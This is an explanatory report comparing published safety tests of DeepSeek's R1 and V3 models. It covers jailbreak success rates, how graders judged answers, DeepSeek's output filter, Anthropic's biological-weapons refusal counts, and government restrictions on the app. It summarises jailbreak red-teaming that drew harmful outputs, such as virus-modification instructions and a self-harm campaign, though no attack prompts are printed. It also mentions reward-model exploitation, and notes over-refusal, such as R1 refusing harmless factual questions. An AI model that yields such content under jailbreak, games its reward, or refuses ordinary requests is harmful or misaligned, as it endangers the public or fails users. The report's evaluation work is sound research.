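Gemma, a small open-weight model from Google, gave harmful answers to one of 200 requests when the researchers asked plainly and to 146 of 200 when they used jailbreaks. R1 gave sixty times as many harmful answers as Gemma to plain requests, but no more when jailbreaks were used. Both results are correct. A user who asks a dangerous question plainly is much more likely to get an answer from R1, while someone with a working jailbreak will do about as well with any of these four models.

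R1 gave 60 harmful answers to plain requests and V3 gave 36, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.01). Under jailbreak attack, R1 gave 145 and V3 gave 132, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Half of the plain-request difference comes from the 28 requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, while the two models gave one harmful answer each to the requests about harassment. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of topics.

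In March 2025, Ying, Zheng and colleagues, who worked mainly in Beijing, published *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, which reports tests of the full R1 and V3. They wrote 3,100 test cases, in Chinese and in English, based on the Chinese government's safety requirements for generative AI services. Across the four broad categories that they could score, R1 answered unsafely an average of 22.5% of the time in Chinese and 62.2% in English, compared with 9.3% and 12.9% for V3.

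They also built 1,000 attack prompts, and V3 did worse than R1 against them. Attacks on V3 succeeded 95% to 100% of the time in most categories, while attacks on R1 typically succeeded 80% to 90% of the time in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. The rates were so close to 100% in almost every category that it matters little which model did worse.

The study's first category of "unsafe" content is violations of "core socialist values", which include incitement to terrorism and ethnic hatred but also subversion of state power and harm to the nation. An answer that breaks these rules might be ordinary political commentary in Spain or the United States. R1's rate in this category was 59.5% in English and 14.8% in Chinese, but not all of the 59.5% was necessarily dangerous by an English-speaking reader's standards. The discrimination result, 54.3% in English, is easier to apply in other countries.

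### Who decides that an answer is harmful?

Most of these figures depend on a program's judgement, because reading thousands of answers is tedious. The program's error rate can differ between models, as it did in the Spanish test. The researchers read the answers that GPT-3.5 had called unsafe and disagreed with its label on 13 of the 161 from the DeepSeek model (8%) and seven of the 20 from o3-mini (35%). Without this check, R1's disadvantage would have looked smaller than it was. They did not read the answers that GPT-3.5 had called safe, more than a thousand for each model, so they may have missed some harmful answers from both.

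People also disagree. Arrieta and colleagues mentioned a case about civilian use of firearms, which many Europeans would judge more severely than people elsewhere. Three of the researchers discussed the borderline cases until they agreed, but the team warned that another group might have reached different totals. Ying and colleagues had people assess all of R1's and V3's answers to the attack prompts, but only a sample of the rest.

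A grader can also mistake incompetence for safety. When Ying and colleagues attacked a DeepSeek model that handles images, it often responded with strings of meaningless words, which the automatic grader counted as safe. The researchers attributed these responses to the model's poor understanding of images, not to any safeguard. R1 has the opposite problem because it writes fluent, confident prose, and a grader checking for harmful content cannot easily tell whether a detailed answer is correct.

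### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek published its own safety results in September 2025, when an article on R1 appeared in *Nature* and the company released a longer version of its paper. The January version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper had almost nothing on safety, but the revised version includes a safety report of about ten pages.

The report describes a filter, called a risk control system, that DeepSeek runs on its own service. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of sensitive terms. If it finds a match, it sends the whole exchange to V3, which checks it against eleven written standards. The system can then withdraw the answer. DeepSeek recommended that anyone offering R1 to the public build something similar.

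For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions. GPT-4o judged the answers, and DeepSeek reported that GPT-4o's verdicts matched people's in more than 95% of sampled cases. DeepSeek then randomly combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates and asked again.

| Model | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack | Refusals under attack |
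|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

DeepSeek's own test confirms the outside testers' main finding. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 86% of the attack prompts, more than twice the rate of any other model in the table. Cisco's 100% and DeepSeek's 86% are close, given that Cisco's program could make repeated attempts at each request.

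DeepSeek concluded that R1's built-in safety was moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is a reasonable summary of the results for plain requests, where R1 scored 25.2% and GPT-4o scored 22.0%, but not of the results under attack, where they scored 85.9% and 30.4%. Part of this gap may come from filters, because DeepSeek tested its rivals as complete services, with whatever protection their owners had added. DeepSeek acknowledged this mismatch, which also affected the Spanish test. The like-for-like comparison is between R1 with its filter and GPT-4o with OpenAI's, and R1 did much better in it.

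The filtered figures are less trustworthy than the unfiltered ones. Anyone can download R1 and test it alone, but only DeepSeek can test its filter on thousands of prompts without having its accounts closed. DeepSeek also chose the questions and the attacks. The filter works by withdrawing answers, so R1's low unsafe rate under attack comes with an 87% refusal rate. In the first weeks after the release, KELA and the Wall Street Journal both obtained harmful answers from DeepSeek's own chat service. The filter may have been weaker then, or their requests may not have triggered it. DeepSeek compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in late February 2025, so at least some of its tests took place after those reports.

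DeepSeek also ran six public safety tests, and R1 did much worse on HarmBench than on the others. On a scale where 100 is perfectly safe, R1 scored 89.3 with the filter and 35.0 without it, while V3 scored 96.0 and 67.0. Several details help explain the 35.0, and they are also relevant to the outside tests that used HarmBench.

- DeepSeek found that R1 did badly on requests to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. HarmBench counts compliance as a failure, which is right for its purpose, but a reader who sees a low score probably imagines something worse than lyrics.
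- DeepSeek replaced the grader. It found the verdicts of Llama-2-13B, a smaller model, unreliable and used GPT-4o instead.
- The score depends on whether the grader sees R1's reasoning. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and judged only the final answer, R1's unfiltered score rose from 35.0 to 58.0. In nearly a quarter of cases, then, the harmful material seems to have been in the reasoning alone.

Marjanović and colleagues left out the copyright category, judged the answers with Llama-Guard, and found 30% of R1's answers to plain HarmBench requests harmful. DeepSeek's own score of 35.0 implies 65%, more than twice the critics' figure. Both results are for the same model on the same collection of requests, so a HarmBench percentage should not be treated as a fixed property of R1.

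DeepSeek's figures for all six tests slightly overstate R1's safety. The average for R1 without the filter, 85.9, uses the unfiltered HarmBench score, but the other five scores are the same in both versions of the average, so only HarmBench shows the filter's effect. DeepSeek took four of those five scores from an independent website run from Stanford. DeepSeek also counted every automatic refusal by a filter as a safe response, for its rivals as well as for itself.

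DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages and reported that unfiltered R1 scored at least 60 out of 100 in each, so it classed none as high-risk. Ying and colleagues, however, had found R1 nearly three times as likely to give an unsafe answer in English as in Chinese. Both results could be right, because the two teams used different questions and DeepSeek gave a refusal four points out of five. DeepSeek's average over 50 languages is also weak evidence about English alone.

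### Did cheap training weaken R1's safeguards?

To explain its result, Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-saving methods, including reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation, "may have compromised its ...". Ying and colleagues similarly guessed that safety might have been neglected in V3's low-cost training. One reader asked Cisco how confident it was and proposed a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had not put much effort into safety.

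Cisco's own post contains evidence against parts of its suggestion. As Cisco explained, DeepSeek used distillation to make smaller models from R1, so distillation cannot have damaged R1 itself. OpenAI's o1-preview, also a reasoning model, had the lowest attack success rate in the chart. Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1, although it is not a reasoning model and came from one of the richest companies in the industry.

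Comparing R1 with V3 is a stronger test, because DeepSeek trained both from V3-Base and the difference between them is mostly R1's reasoning training. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) put risky questions in Chinese to both models and measured how often they refused. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, tested updated versions of both, R1-0528 and the March 2025 V3, with 120 harmful requests and a set of jailbreaks.

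| Study | Type of request | R1, unsafe | V3, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marjanović and colleagues | Plain | 30.0% | 18.0% |
| Ying and colleagues, Chinese | Plain | 22.5% | 9.3% |
| Ying and colleagues, English | Plain | 62.2% | 12.9% |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, no filter | Plain | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report*, updated versions | Plain | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| Marjanović and colleagues | Attack | 72.5% | 66.0% |
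| Ying and colleagues | Attack | mostly 80% to 95% | mostly 95% to 100% |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, no filter | Attack | 85.9% | 36.4% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report*, updated versions | Attack | 39.6% | 66.7% |

Three teams, including DeepSeek's own, found the original R1 less safe than V3 on plain requests. The exception among tests of the original models is *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, where R1 refused 7.6 to 7.8 percentage points more often than V3. Neither model gave many harmful answers in that test (none for R1, 0.43% for V3), so it mostly measured how readily the models declined sensitive questions in Chinese. This fits with another result, in which R1 lost accuracy on a Chinese factual test because it refused too much.

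Tests gave conflicting results on whether R1 or V3 is less safe under jailbreak attacks. DeepSeek found R1 far worse, Marjanović and colleagues found no clear difference, and the other two studies found V3 worse. The result seems to depend on which attacks the testers chose.

So the evidence supports a narrower claim than Cisco's. Something in the training that turned V3-Base into R1 made it more likely than V3 to answer plainly harmful requests. The updated versions do not show this, which suggests that DeepSeek could correct the problem without removing reasoning. The later model V3.1 allows a more direct comparison because users can switch its reasoning on and off. In the *FlagEval Findings Report*, it gave slightly fewer harmful answers with reasoning on (26.7% against 28.3%), and also fewer under attack (25.0% against 34.4%). Results for other companies' models were mixed, and Alibaba's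 Qwen3-235B was markedly worse with reasoning on.

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper contains a more specific possible cause. DeepSeek trained a scoring model on 106,000 prompts with answers it had labelled safe or unsafe, and used the model's scores as the reward for harmlessness. It applied this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because it had found that a model trained for longer against such scores may learn to exploit the scoring instead of improving. DeepSeek's stated reason for keeping the harmlessness training brief was therefore technical, not financial.

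Visible reasoning may also explain R1's higher rates, as Ying and colleagues argued. DeepSeek's HarmBench figures partly support this: without a filter, R1 scored 32 points below V3, and hiding the reasoning closed 23 of those points. Most of R1's disadvantage in that test therefore came from text that o1 would not have shown its users. DeepSeek had tried to prevent this by judging harmlessness on the reasoning as well as the answer during training.

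None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of cost. V3 was also cheap by the industry's standards, and R1 was built on its base model, so the savings they shared cannot explain a difference between them. Testing Cisco's suggestion properly would require an expensive version of R1 that differed from the real one only in its budget.

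## What was found about biological weapons, and what was held back?

DeepSeek's model failed safety tests on subjects ranging from song lyrics to terrorism, and only a few testers looked closely at weapons. The best-known claim, from Dario Amodei, was that the model would provide information about biological weapons. Anthropic published no figures to support this until late June. Those figures confirmed that the model seldom refused such questions, but also showed that it performed much worse than Anthropic's own models on most tests of the subject.

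### How Anthropic's claim changed

In the ChinaTalk interview of 5 February, Amodei said that Anthropic's national-security tests measure whether a model can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done so badly because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information.

The test Amodei described measures what a model knows, but the result he gave was about whether the model refused to answer. A model that knew only what is in textbooks would produce nothing of concern even if it answered every question. Amodei did not say how much rare information DeepSeek's model had produced. He thought current models were not yet "literally dangerous in this way" but might be later that year or the next.

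Anthropic put a more careful version in writing a month later. The White House science office had asked for advice on a national AI plan, and Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March that R1 had answered "most" of its questions about biological weaponization, even when the questioner clearly had malicious intent. It added that DeepSeek did not show direct capabilities relevant to national security.

The first figures came on 25 June, when Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified before the US House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) describes tests of the original R1 and the updated R1-0528. Anthropic asked R1-0528 a set of 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that experts had rated as concerning, and it refused four. Two Claude 4 models, Anthropic's newest at the time, refused 13 and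 12.

In September, Clark answered further written questions from the committee in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025). He repeated the three counts and wrote that the R1 models did not have capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". Representative Haley Stevens assumed in one question that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". By Clark's count, Claude refused about half, but he gave her the numbers without pointing out that they contradicted her.

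### What 24 questions can show

| Model | Refusals, of 24 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 | 17% | 5% to 37% |
| Claude 4 model | 13 | 54% | 33% to 74% |
| Claude 4 model | 12 | 50% | 29% to 71% |

The intervals are wide but still allow some conclusions. If R1-0528 refused half of all questions like these, it would have less than a one in a thousand chance of refusing four or fewer out of 24. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.015 for the comparison with the first Claude model and about 0.03 for the second, so the difference is probably real.

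A paired test would be better, because all three models were apparently asked the same questions, but it requires knowing which questions each model refused, and Clark gave only totals. Depending on how much the refusals overlapped, the paired *p*-value could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.05 against the first Claude model and from 0.008 to 0.08 against the second.

Clark also wrote that R1-0528 fell well below "the expected 50% refusal threshold for such dangerous content". He did not say who set this threshold or why it was 50%. One of the Claude models met it exactly. A model that refused half of such questions in the long run would fall below the threshold in about 42% of tests this size. The threshold is useful for spotting a model that hardly refuses, but it can't distinguish between two models with similar refusal rates.

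Clark also did not give some details that affect a refusal count: whether Anthropic asked each question once or several times, who decided what counted as a refusal, and whether the requests went through DeepSeek's own service, where a filter might have withdrawn some answers.

Amodei's "no blocks" and Clark's four refusals describe different versions, so both could be true. Amodei was referring to a model that Anthropic had tested by early February, almost four months before R1-0528 came out, and DeepSeek may have made its model slightly more cautious in between. The counts alone can't show that it did. Even if the earlier model had refused none of the 24 questions, a rise to four would have a *p*-value of about 0.11.

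Taken literally, though, Amodei's phrase is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own statement in its March filing that the original R1 had answered "most" of the questions. It also conflicts with Schechner's report in the Wall Street Journal that the major developers' apps, including DeepSeek's, refused direct requests to explain how to make weapons of mass destruction. Amodei was probably exaggerating in conversation. Clark's later wording, "rarely refused", is better supported.

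### How much the models knew

Whether a model's help would matter depends on how good its answers are. Clark's testimony includes some evidence of this, total scores on a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens.

| Model | Released | Score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original R1 | January 2025 | about 17 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | about 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 |
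| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | over 80 |

On these tests, the models that refused more often also scored higher on knowledge. Someone who got past Claude Sonnet 4's safeguards would have had a far better assistant than someone using R1-0528. However, Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude and close their accounts.

Clark's summary for the committee was less careful than the figures he attached. He said systems from companies like DeepSeek "exhibit the same risks" as Anthropic's but lack the measures that reduce them, though scores of 22 and over 80 do not indicate the same risk. He also said the main intervention Anthropic could see in DeepSeek's models was making them conform to Communist Party doctrine. But DeepSeek had also trained R1 for harmlessness, and in its own tests R1 gave unsafe answers to only about a quarter of plain requests, even without its filter.

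The one exception to the low scores was on the hardest questions in one test about biological weaponization, where the R1 models did better than the newest Claude models and both did better than human experts. Clark called this interesting but did not explain it. He didn't say whether Claude had lost points by refusing to answer, which would make the result less surprising.

The nearest thing to an independent measurement came in August 2025 from OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek, working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from new technology. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked whether releasing OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, would make dangerous knowledge more available than it already was. To answer this, they needed scores for the open-weight models that people could already download,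 including R1-0528.

SecureBio's four tests covered laboratory work with human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and broader biology questions. OpenAI had deliberately made a version of gpt-oss as capable in biology as it could. On average, this version performed about as well as o3, OpenAI's strong closed reasoning model. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level for biology, at which a model would give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. R1-0528 scored lower than o3, which supports Clark's view that the model added no materially new risk.

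The result also puts R1-0528 much closer to the leading American models than Anthropic's scores do. Anthropic's total covers designing and acquiring pathogens, while SecureBio's tests mostly measure knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. R1-0528 may have been good at answering hard questions and poor at the longer tasks, which would also fit the exception Clark reported.

Wallace and colleagues had reason to rate R1-0528 highly, because the stronger the models already available to download looked, the less harm OpenAI would seem to do by releasing another. But they noted that they had not tried to improve the biological abilities of DeepSeek's model as they had with their own, so its score understates what a determined expert could get from it.

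Tests of this kind measure knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers later models, likewise describes SecureBio's virology test as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Public multiple-choice tests are even weaker evidence. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on removing dangerous material from training data, describes the widely used WMDP-Bio test as gameable. Its researchers removed every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868.

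Anthropic had run one uplift trial on its own model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. As of July 2025, the institute listed no trials by DeepSeek or the five other developers it covered. Nobody had published a trial on R1, so the claim that R1 posed no materially new risk rests on comparisons of test scores.

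Amodei's guess about timing turned out to be reasonable. In May 2025 Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's work on dangerous capabilities, wrote in Lawfare that testing teams had found earlier leading models too weak to cause extreme harm, but that nobody could count on this any longer. He asked what would happen when a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" became widely available. By August OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry.

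### Enkrypt AI's multiple

In its press release of 31 January, *DeepSeek R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content*, Enkrypt AI claimed that R1 was 3.5 times as likely as o1 and Claude 3 Opus to produce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content. The company's full *Red Teaming Report* (2025) states that 13% of attacks on R1 succeeded, twice the rate for GPT-4o. These multiples imply rates of about 4% for o1 and Claude 3 Opus and between 6% and 7% for GPT-4o.

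The report describes its method in one sentence. Enkrypt's team put malicious queries about chemistry, biology and cybersecurity to the model and assessed its responses. The "CBRN" score therefore includes hacking, and the description doesn't mention radiological or nuclear queries. The report gives no separate rate for biology, so the 13% could be mostly chemistry or mostly computer code. It also doesn't give the number of queries. If there were 100 for each model, R1 would have produced such content 13 times and o1 about four times, with a *p*-value of about 0.04. With fewer queries, the difference could easily be due to chance.

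The one example in the report concerns how a chemical weapon damages DNA, which toxicology textbooks cover. The answer doesn't explain how to make or use the weapon. Enkrypt nonetheless called it "a clear biosecurity threat" in its press release. If the other successes were similar, they would be evidence that R1 would discuss weapons, but not that it gave anyone uplift.

Enkrypt's 13% seems low beside Anthropic's finding that R1-0528 answered 20 of 24 questions. This may be partly because Enkrypt counted only graduate-level content as a success, so a vague or useless answer would have counted as a failure even if the model had not refused. The two companies also used different questions and versions of R1.

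Enkrypt's later results show how much its rates depend on the method. In a press release that CIO Influence published, the company reported CBRN attack success rates for six Western models, ranging from 14.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 84.3% for a model from the French company Mistral, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 72.8%. R1's rate in January was 13%, slightly below the lowest of these, but that doesn't make it the safest of the seven. The later test also covered radiological and nuclear threats, and its attacks were probably much stronger. R1's 13% is only meaningful next to the figures for other models from the same test.

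### The Wall Street Journal's test

The Journal's reporters tested DeepSeek's chatbot themselves and found that it gave instructions for modifying bird flu. Ukrainska Pravda, summarising the article, described these as instructions for a bioweapon attack. The chatbot also wrote a manifesto defending Hitler, a phishing email containing malicious code, and a social-media campaign that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

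The reporters got these answers by jailbreaking the chatbot, because it refused direct requests about weapons. The title of The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode on the story, *Dangerous Content Can Be Coaxed From DeepSeek* (2025), is a fair summary. The American chatbots refused similar requests, so DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker in these cases. But reporters can't judge whether instructions for modifying a virus would work.

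### What each publisher released

None of the publishers released everything, and they differed in how much they withheld. The findings of the most cautious publisher were the hardest to check.

| Publication | Overall verdict | Scores | Questions | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Worst of nearly all models tested, but not yet dangerous | None | Subject only | None |
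| Anthropic, March 2025 | Answers most weaponization questions, no direct national-security capability | None | Subject only | None |
| Anthropic, June and September 2025 | Rarely refuses, no materially new risk | Refusals out of 24, and approximate pathogen scores (June) | Number, subject and level only | None |
| Enkrypt AI, January 2025 | "High" CBRN risk | 13% and three multiples, without the number of queries | One example | One, at length |
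| Wall Street Journal, February 2025 | Easier to jailbreak than ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | Comparison in words | Described by topic | Described by topic, with a quotation from the teenage campaign |

Anthropic's main stated reason for secrecy was to protect the tests. Clark told the committee that national-security tests should stay private so that AI developers can't game them, such as by training a model on the questions. For example, he said some public tests suggested that R1-0528 was approaching the best American models, but Anthropic's private tests showed that it was not. Publishing questions about weapons could also be dangerous, since a reader could learn from a well-chosen question which problems are worth solving, but Clark didn't rely on this argument.

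He cited no law or government order that required Anthropic to keep anything back, and Anthropic alone decided what to say about DeepSeek's model. Its voluntary agreement with the US AI Safety Institute covered tests of its own models, and Clark stressed that even for those, Anthropic decided whether and when to release them.

Other publishers also decided for themselves what to hold back. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested a distilled R1 model alongside GPT-4o and other models in February 2025. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), it printed GPT-4o's answer to a question about anthrax but left out several parts and censored details such as exact ingredients. Wallace and colleagues shared only high-level details of how they had made gpt-oss more capable, and they did not release the altered model. They thought the benefit of openness outweighed the small amount of help the high-level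 details would give an attacker.

Enkrypt, by contrast, printed its example at length. This probably did little harm because the answer was textbook science, but nobody outside the company had to approve publication. If the test had turned up something new, the same few people would have decided whether to print it.

### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic used the finding to argue for policies that would hurt its competitor. In the March filing, Anthropic described R1's answers on biological weapons and then asked the government to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which were still legal. In September, when Stevens asked how urgent the threat from models like R1 was, Clark reported the refusal counts and then urged Congress to keep DeepSeek from getting the computing power it needed to overtake American companies.

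The finding does not lead directly to chip controls, which could not make R1 refuse more requests. In the interview, Amodei's argument for the controls was about later models. He said that American companies can all be brought under one law but the United States and China cannot, so an American lead is needed to leave time for safety. With a two-year lead, developers might spend six months of it making their systems safe. If the two countries are level, neither can risk slowing down. Someone can accept everything Anthropic reported about R1 and still reject this argument.

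Chinese commentators mostly attacked Amodei's motive. ChinaTalk collected reactions after several WeChat accounts published full translations of the interview. One of the translations, which included his criticism of authoritarian government, later disappeared. There were charges of "technological hegemony" and double standards, and an investment blogger argued that Amodei considered containing China more important than AI safety and was subtly shifting the blame for AI's risks onto China. A Weibo user said many people were already annoyed that Claude often blocked harmless content. None of the commenters ChinaTalk translated disputed that DeepSeek's model would answer questions about biological weapons.

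Several of Anthropic's statements don't fit the suspicion of a pretext, though that suspicion is reasonable. A company that only wanted to frighten Congress would not have told it that R1 posed no materially new risk, or that its own models scored more than twice as high as R1 on pathogen tests. Anthropic also warned in its March filing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. It has continued to publish unflattering results about itself. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports the company's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests where they operated a computer.

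These admissions also support Anthropic's commercial message that it is the careful company, so they don't settle the question of motive. The relationship between the two companies has since become more hostile. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of probing Claude with mass prompts (Hockley, 2026, *Anthropic names Chinese labs ‘targeting’ Claude with mass prompts*). In the 2025 interview, Amodei had declined to comment on similar allegations involving OpenAI's models.

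Anthropic gave its reasons for speaking. Amodei appealed to DeepSeek's engineers, but he also thought that only very strong evidence of danger would persuade the United States and China to cooperate, and he told people who wanted a pause that their first task should be producing that evidence. In its written submissions, Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model quickly, foreign or American, and used R1 as an example of why. Clark acknowledged that Anthropic had less national-security expertise than the government and asked for official tests that people would accept as legitimate.

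His request partly answers the objection that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim. Nobody else could repeat the 24-question test, because only Anthropic had the questions. But several other researchers wrote their own tests and also found that R1 answered many harmful questions that better-protected models refused. The pathogen scores are harder to confirm. SecureBio's tests are the best substitute, and they suggest a smaller gap between R1-0528 and the American models than Anthropic reported.

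## What did governments do, and when did any of them publish tests?

Governments began restricting DeepSeek's app within ten days of R1's release. The first detailed government test results came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after the release. Until then, officials mostly banned the app from government devices or warned people about it. They cited concerns about personal data and Chinese access to government information, not about what R1 would tell someone who asked for help with a weapon.

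### Early restrictions and warnings

| Date (2025) | Body | Act | Stated ground | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | US Navy, NASA | Told staff not to use DeepSeek | Security and privacy | Their own staff |
| 30 January | Italy's data protection authority | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing personal data | EU data protection law | DeepSeek |
| 31 January | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | Ban in government agencies | Information security | Government agencies |
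| End of January | Dutch privacy regulator | Warning and investigation | Data collection | Nobody |
| 4 February | Australia's Department of Home Affairs | Ban on government devices | Security risk to the government | Federal agencies |
| 9 February | South Korea's National Intelligence Service | Warning to agencies | Excessive data collection | Nobody |
| Mid-February | South Korea's privacy regulator | Suspension of new downloads | Data protection law | DeepSeek |

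None of these bodies reported testing R1 for dangerous capabilities. Some of them may have done so privately.

Italy's case is the best documented because the authority, the Garante, published its whole order. On 28 January, it announced in a press release, *IA* (2025), that it had asked DeepSeek's two companies what personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept it in China. The companies replied that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), its announcement of 30 January. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a study of the regulatory response, the Garante was the first Western authority to impose a ban.

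The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order itself, relies on Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante found several breaches:

- The companies had not explained the main points it asked about (Article 31).
- The privacy policy was incomplete and only in English (Articles 12 to 14), and it did not give a legal basis for each use of the data (Article 6).
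- The companies stored the data in China without the safeguards that the regulation requires (Article 32).
- They had not appointed a representative in the EU (Article 27).

The app had disappeared from Italian app stores, but the website still worked for people who had already registered. The Garante took this as proof that DeepSeek was serving people in Italy, regardless of what the companies said about their plans.

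All of these breaches concern users' data. The order applied to DeepSeek's two companies and their service, so an Italian company could have downloaded R1 the next day and run it on its own server. The Garante also had no reason to examine what information about pathogens the model could provide, because that was irrelevant to the articles it cited.

DeepSeek appointed an EU representative in late May, almost four months after the order, according to *DeepSeek and the China data question*, an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP also warned regulators against relying on the GDPR's rules for sending data abroad, which may not apply when users type directly into a service run from China. The Garante had avoided this problem by treating the storage of data in China as a security failure.

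In South Korea, the intelligence service and the privacy regulator acted separately. The National Intelligence Service said on 9 February that it had sent a notice urging government agencies to take precautions. It accused the app of collecting too much personal data, including typing patterns that could identify a user. It also examined the chatbot's answers, but only for political bias, by asking the same questions in different languages. In Korean, the chatbot called kimchi a Korean dish, and in Chinese it said that kimchi came from China.

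The privacy regulator then announced the suspension of new downloads. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026), a country-by-country list, reports that this followed DeepSeek's admission that it had not taken proper account of South Korean data protection rules. Existing users could keep using the app, which returned to the stores in late April. The restriction gave the regulator leverage, since DeepSeek could get its app back by fixing its privacy policy, but no regulator had asked it to fix R1's safeguards.

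Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal agencies' devices on security grounds. The Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), a set of rules for these agencies, lets the head of the Department of Home Affairs issue mandatory directions after considering technical advice. The department's *PSPF Direction Update* (2025) announced that agencies had to remove the products and stop staff from installing them. Startup Daily's *Chinese gen AI app DeepSeek has been banned from Australian government devices* (2025) quoted department secretary Stephanie Foster, who cited "an unacceptable level of security risk to the Australian Government". The article mentions a departmental risk assessment but not whether it covered R1's answers.

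Australian officials seem to have treated DeepSeek as another case of foreign software on government machines. The department's list, *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, includes similar directions against TikTok, from April 2023, and the Russian security company Kaspersky, issued 17 days after DeepSeek's. Neither company's product was a chatbot. Officials also had private advice about DeepSeek's ties to China. According to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, the security company CyberCX had assessed the week before the ban that DeepSeek was almost certainly subject to direction by the Chinese government.

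The state of Victoria later explicitly distinguished the service from the model. Its *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* exempts open-source language models that agencies run on their own systems with suitable precautions, as long as the whole codebase is available for inspection. It isn't clear whether R1 would qualify, because its published weights are numbers, not readable code. Agencies that need the app for law enforcement or regulatory work must use a separate device, a generic email address and only public information. These precautions protect the government's data but would not stop the chatbot from giving a harmful answer.

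Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies on 31 January not to use DeepSeek, citing the risk that information would leak across the border. The premier extended the ban to the whole public sector a few days later. In the United States, the Navy issued a warning, then Texas imposed the first state ban, and then NASA took measures, according to ComplexDiscovery, a publication for legal-technology professionals. In the Netherlands, the privacy regulator urged caution in January, and by late July the government had barred civil servants from using the app under a policy on countries with offensive hacking programmes, Insurance Journal reported.

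Not every government was wary. Insurance Journal also reported that in early February Vladimir Putin had told Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, to work with Chinese researchers on joint AI projects.

### The safety institutes in early 2025

The US and British AI safety institutes were the obvious bodies to test R1, but neither appears to have published an evaluation of it in the first months of 2025. They may still have tested it, since both could download the weights and had staff who did this kind of work. A government might well keep a finding about biological weapons secret.

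On 28 January the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that the National Security Council was examining what the DeepSeek app meant for national security. The council published no findings. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, later published a post about models that had found the answers to test questions online. It listed R1 and R1-0528 among the models run on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, but gave no dates for the runs. The list also includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already available when R1 came out, so the tests of R1 might date from early 2025, but they could equally date from that summer.

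The public evidence suggests that outsiders did not know of any official result. Anthropic was still asking Congress for official tests in June.

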